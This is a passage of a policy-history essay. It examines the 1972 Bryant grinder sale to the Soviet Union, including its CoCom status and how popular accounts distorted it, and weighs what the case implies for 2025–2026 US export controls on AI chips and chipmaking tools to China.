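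In 1978 the government licensed the export of technical data on protective coatings for metal, which had uses in military jet engines. It revoked the licences in 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, although it had essentially the same information as when it granted them.

Garn chose these eight cases because they were controversial, so they are not a fair sample of all licences. Officials can also recognise a risk without judging its size correctly. Still, the cases suggest that if approving the grinders was a mistake, it was a mistake of policy. Officials could use the critical-technologies list to identify dangerous machines, but in 1972 they had already been warned about the grinders and had at first voted against the sale.

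### Was the sale a CoCom exception?

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls, present the Bryant sale as one of the exceptions that weakened CoCom during détente. To get an exception, a member government formally asked the others to let it sell something on the shared embargo list. According to a separate GAO report on export licensing, the State Department prepared the American position on such requests with the unanimous agreement of several other departments.

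GAO's 1983 report suggests instead that the grinders were not on the CoCom list. The failed attempt to bring such grinders under CoCom control would have made little sense if they had already been listed. Elsewhere in the report, GAO distinguished between CoCom and American controls. It called the milling machines licensed for the Kama River plant in 1972 "COCOM items", but described the gear-cutting machines as subject to American control and not to the CoCom embargo. GAO also recorded that when an American firm wanted to sell a welding laser to a Soviet car factory in 1978, Washington asked CoCom for approval and another member objected. Its account of the grinders mentions no such request.

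The grinders were therefore almost certainly under American control alone. Such controls were common. In 1979, according to Fasick, the United States controlled 38 categories of goods in addition to the 105 on the international list. A general entry on machine tools in the 1972 list might have covered some version of the grinder, and the wording of that list would settle the question. CoCom did at times deal with the bearings themselves. Its *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Proposed Italian Export of Bearings* (1959) concerns a planned sale to the Soviet Union, and readers could easily assume that the machines had the same status.

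Washington seems to have tried to create a common rule with its allies, failed, and then given up its own rule. An exception would mean that it had asked its allies to waive an existing common rule. This difference affects what the sale can illustrate.

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, which often appears alongside the Bryant sale, clearly broke the rules. Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom prohibited, and a Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. Its reasoning was much like the Commerce Department's in 1972, but Commerce, unlike Toshiba, had the legal power to approve the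 sale. Tougher enforcement might have stopped the milling machines, but it would not have stopped the grinders, because the United States had licensed their export.

### The version that survived

Antony Sutton did much to keep the story going after the hearings. His book on Western help for the Soviet military, *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy*, covers the sale in a chapter called "The Deaf Mutes and the Soviet Missile Threat", under the heading "American Ball Bearings for Missile Guidance Systems". The heading misdescribes a sale of machines as a supply of bearings and treats the bearings' military use as settled, although the *Post*'s headline had said "reportedly" and the 1979 testimony had also been hedged.

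Phyllis Schlafly's website and other popular accounts shortened the story further, and some added the claim about Kissinger. They tend to omit the details that complicate the case: the Swiss and Japanese machines, the Soviet missile programme that was well under way before the grinders arrived, and the Leningrad factory that was soon building its own grinders. They often omit the initial refusal in 1972 too, although it is the best evidence that officials knew what they were selling.

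Scholars have been more cautious, but some still make the military claim. Lind and Mastanduno write that the machines "likely" helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. That is a defensible guess about the upgraded missiles of the late 1970s. But the intelligence agencies had rejected by 1981 the claim that the machines improved the guidance of the first MIRVed missiles, which were the ones that made the sale notorious.

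## What can the case support in arguments over AI chips and chipmaking tools?

Few people arguing about chip exports to China seem to mention the Bryant sale by name. The clearest exception is Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which gives it one sentence as an example of how détente weakened CoCom. The paper says the machines "likely" improved Soviet guidance and cites a single page of Gustafson's study, but that page reports the intelligence agencies' view that the grinders arrived too late. Two pages later, Gustafson writes that any military benefit the Soviet Union got from foreign grinders did not come from Bryant's. His conclusion fits the first MIRVed missiles better than the upgraded ones, but it gives little support to the claim that Bryant's machines "likely" improved guidance.

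Lind and Mastanduno's wider argument doesn't depend on the Bryant sale, which is a doubtful example. They think that lists of controlled goods tend to grow, because most advanced technology has some military use and politicians fear looking soft. They also expect goods to leak through smuggling, espionage and waivers, and allies to quarrel over the cost. During détente, CoCom exceptions ran into the thousands each year. The Bryant sale would work better as an example of disagreement among supplier countries, since Washington gave up its own control after failing to secure a common one. Mastanduno is more optimistic about controls than the article might suggest. In a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, he said they are worth the effort if governments keep the list short and expect only a modest gain.

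Other writers use different Cold War comparisons. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told senators in *AI and the American Dream* that the United States "would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union". Alperovitch made the same point about the space race in testimony to a House committee. Lewis's *H200*, an essay against tight chip controls, uses the machine tools that made Soviet submarines quieter. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* starts with CoCom's limits on computers, and *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) draws on controls against the Soviet Union in general.

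In 1972 Washington licensed the sale of machines for making a component used in both missiles and airliners. Most decisions about chips and chipmaking tools are closer to that than to selling Moscow rockets, so the rocket comparison makes the choice look too easy.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, but its policy on Nvidia's chips has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. It allowed them again that summer, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese critical minerals. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, and officials have reviewed applications one by one since January 2026, according to Reuters'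 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries under the H200 licences were still negligible in July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

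Another rule took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American users.

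Controls on chipmaking tools depend heavily on allied governments. The most important tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) print finer patterns than the older kind, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV). The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, bars EUV exports to China and requires licences for some of the better DUV machines, while Japan requires export licences for 23 categories of tools, according to the market research firm TrendForce. In December 2024, the US added 24 types of tools to its control list and extended its control over foreign-made equipment.

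The H20 and H200 decisions resemble the best-documented part of the Bryant case. In 1972, officials also reversed a refusal after a summit where trade was part of the bargain. Lind and Mastanduno argue that a government undermines the military purpose of controls when it trades them for other concessions. The Bryant files show that diplomacy can change a licensing decision when the technical facts have barely changed. That doesn't prove such trades are always bad, and access to critical minerals may be very valuable.

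### The machines that make the chips

The Bryant grinders were used to make bearings, much as lithography machines are used to make chips, so the sale is more relevant to chipmaking tools than to Nvidia's products. Feith himself distinguishes between finished chips, which give China computing power now, and the tools, which let it make its own chips later.

DUV machines are the closest match to the case. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that China has several hundred of them, and expects them to be capable of printing millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) in 2026. Factories can expose the same layer several times to print finer patterns than a DUV machine can in one exposure, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. By the CIA's account, making missile bearings on Soviet grinders would have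 been similarly slow and wasteful.

The buyers' needs differ greatly in scale, however. If the CIA was right, a few good grinders could make all the bearings that Soviet missile designers wanted, so a control that let those few through would have achieved almost nothing against the missile programme. Demand for AI chips has no such limit, because a developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. A control that only reduces the number of chips can therefore still hold a developer back.

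Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total computing power. Smuggling in that proportion would have made a control on grinders pointless, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek still complain publicly that they lack chips.

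### Who else could supply them?

Foreign availability was the official reason for approving the grinders. That argument is much weaker now for the most advanced chipmaking tools, because China cannot simply turn to another country for EUV machines. Feith credits American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 for keeping the machines out of China. In 1972 the Defense Department did not wait for a similar approach to Switzerland. Dutch cooperation doesn't prove that the Swiss would have agreed, since the Netherlands is a NATO ally and Switzerland was neutral.

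Older tools are more like the grinders. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours tight controls, notes in a policy brief that ASML has serviced machines already in China and that Japan's Tokyo Electron has sold key inputs to Chinese firms (FDD 2026). It concedes that Washington cannot fully prevent China from building up its chip factories.

The United States now claims authority over foreign-made equipment that depends on American technology, a means of pressure that GAO's account of the Swiss grinders does not mention. Almost every chip factory in the world uses American technology. FDD wants Washington to raise the possibility of using this power unilaterally if the Dutch and Japanese governments will not close the gaps. Lind and Mastanduno warn that such pressure angers allies and encourages foreign firms to design American parts out of their products. They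 point to satellites, where the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 under similar restrictions.

For finished chips, by contrast, the main alternative supplier is Huawei, a Chinese company. According to Feith's figures, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Institute for Progress, which Feith cites, expects the United States to produce computing capacity equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000.

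These numbers can be consistent with AEI's millions of dies. If each Huawei processor contains two dies and does an eighth of the work of a B300, two million dies would equal about 125,000 B300s, which is within the institute's range. In 1972 Commerce's technician could see two machines side by side and call them comparable, but Huawei's chips are clearly not comparable to Nvidia's best. Feith considers even the H200 far beyond anything China can make at scale.

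### Inspection, copying and age

Military use is about as hard to rule out in a Chinese chip factory as it was in a Soviet bearing plant. In a February 2026 letter, eight members of Congress from both parties complained that checks in China require advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and are escorted by Chinese security personnel. *Building Our Enemy*, an article in the strongly partisan magazine The New American, reprints much of the letter. Chips in foreign data centres are easier to supervise, at least in principle, because the operator can see who rents them and cut off a customer.

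The same letter calls each important tool that enters China "a permanent loss of American leverage". That describes the grinders better than lithography machines. The Il'ich factory had made exact copies of Bryant's machine by about 1974, so it evidently did not need Bryant for long. Lithography machines need maintenance and software updates, which is why Washington has pressed ASML to stop providing them. A supplier can keep some influence after such a sale if its government is willing to use it.

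Copying a lithography machine is also much harder than copying a grinder. China has owned foreign DUV machines for years and still buys chipmaking tools in enormous volumes, which suggests that having a working example is not enough to make a copy. But China is trying, and Huawei has hired former ASML employees for a large research centre meant to build such machines. This is why some witnesses in Congress want to control parts as well as complete tools. Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst, told a House hearing that Washington had failed to deny China "the machines that make the machines", according to Medill on the Hill (2025). In the Bryant case, controlling parts would have meant restricting the spindles and other components that the Il'ich factory needed to build grinders.

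China also seems much better than the Soviet Union at spreading a technology once it has acquired it. By Gustafson's account, Soviet industry rarely managed this outside military fields. Lind and Mastanduno contrast this with China's solar panel industry, for which the government supplied leadership and money, created demand at home, and drew on Australian expertise and Californian venture capital. China now accounts for 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports. Feith replies that none of this has happened at the frontier of AI chips, because controls deny China time, tools and know-how.

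Tools also stay useful longer than AI chips. By 1972 Bryant had been selling a Centalign-B for at least ten years, and Soviet buyers still wanted it. DUV machines are also an old design, but they can make chips that are not far behind the most advanced ones. An AI chip falls behind within a few years, so a bad decision to sell one does less lasting damage, apart from whatever the buyer develops with it in the meantime. The Bryant sale is therefore a poor guide to selling the H200, though a better one to selling DUV machines.

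### What supporters of tight controls can use

Supporters of export controls argue that China lacks computing power, that computing power will largely decide the contest in AI, and that controls can preserve the American lead. In a statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Matthew Pottinger calls China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States (FDD, 2026). McGuire (2025), a former State Department official, considers controls on chipmaking tools Washington's most decisive leverage.

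The Bryant case supports giving priority to controls on chipmaking tools. The grinders probably helped Soviet industry mainly by raising output, and chipmaking tools could do the same for Chinese chipmakers. The case also supports the distrust that advocates of export controls have for buyers' promises of civilian use. It has no bearing on how much computing power matters for AI.

The case is less helpful on whether denial works. Refusing Bryant's licences would probably have achieved little unless every other supplier had refused too. The sale therefore supports tight controls only if the Netherlands and Japan share them. Gustafson proposed a similar test in 1981. He wanted to control technology only if it would remove a basic obstacle to Soviet innovation and the Americans were "in a unique position to deny" it. Bryant's grinders would have failed this test, while EUV machines pass easily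 if the allies count as part of the American position.

Feith also denies that controls drive China to replace foreign technology, since it did so in high-speed rail, drones and other industries that faced no comparable controls. The Soviet Union's work on its own grinders gives this some support, because the developers got approval in 1971, while trade was expanding. Gustafson considered whether fear of a cut-off had caused the effort and concluded that rising demand for bearings and the growing drawbacks of importing machines explained it better. One of those drawbacks was political, though, and American policy had already blocked an order from Bryant's Soviet customers in 1961.

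### What the critics can use

Lewis argues that American officials have repeatedly underestimated how quickly other countries find substitutes and how badly controls hurt American firms. Kumar (2025) claims in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that controls pushed China into building its own AI hardware.

The grinder case solidly supports the first half of Lewis's argument. Soviet buyers had found other suppliers by 1972, and Soviet factories were producing substitutes in series within about five years. The case gives less support to Kumar's claim, because the Soviet effort began without a new embargo to provoke it. But Gustafson's study also reports that the Soviet government made synthetic diamonds a high priority after the West embargoed industrial diamonds, which supports Kumar. Controls can evidently provoke substitution, though a government may also want it for other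 reasons.

Lewis writes that Washington tightened export controls on machine tools after the submarine affair and that this drove American makers out of business. The Bryant evidence suggests that the trouble started earlier. Some American bearing firms were already buying Japanese grinders in 1972. Export controls didn't apply to Bryant's sales to these firms, so they presumably thought the Japanese machines were better or cheaper. Controls may still have made the decline worse.

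Critics of export controls sometimes add that selling chips to China would keep its companies dependent on American technology. The Bryant case weakens this argument more than their others. The Soviet government bought Bryant's machines while it was developing replacements, and Soviet accounts later boasted that those replacements had made further imports unnecessary. The licence brought Bryant a large order but apparently no lasting customer. Nvidia may have had the same problem with the H200, since James reported that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market when the first licensed H200s arrived.
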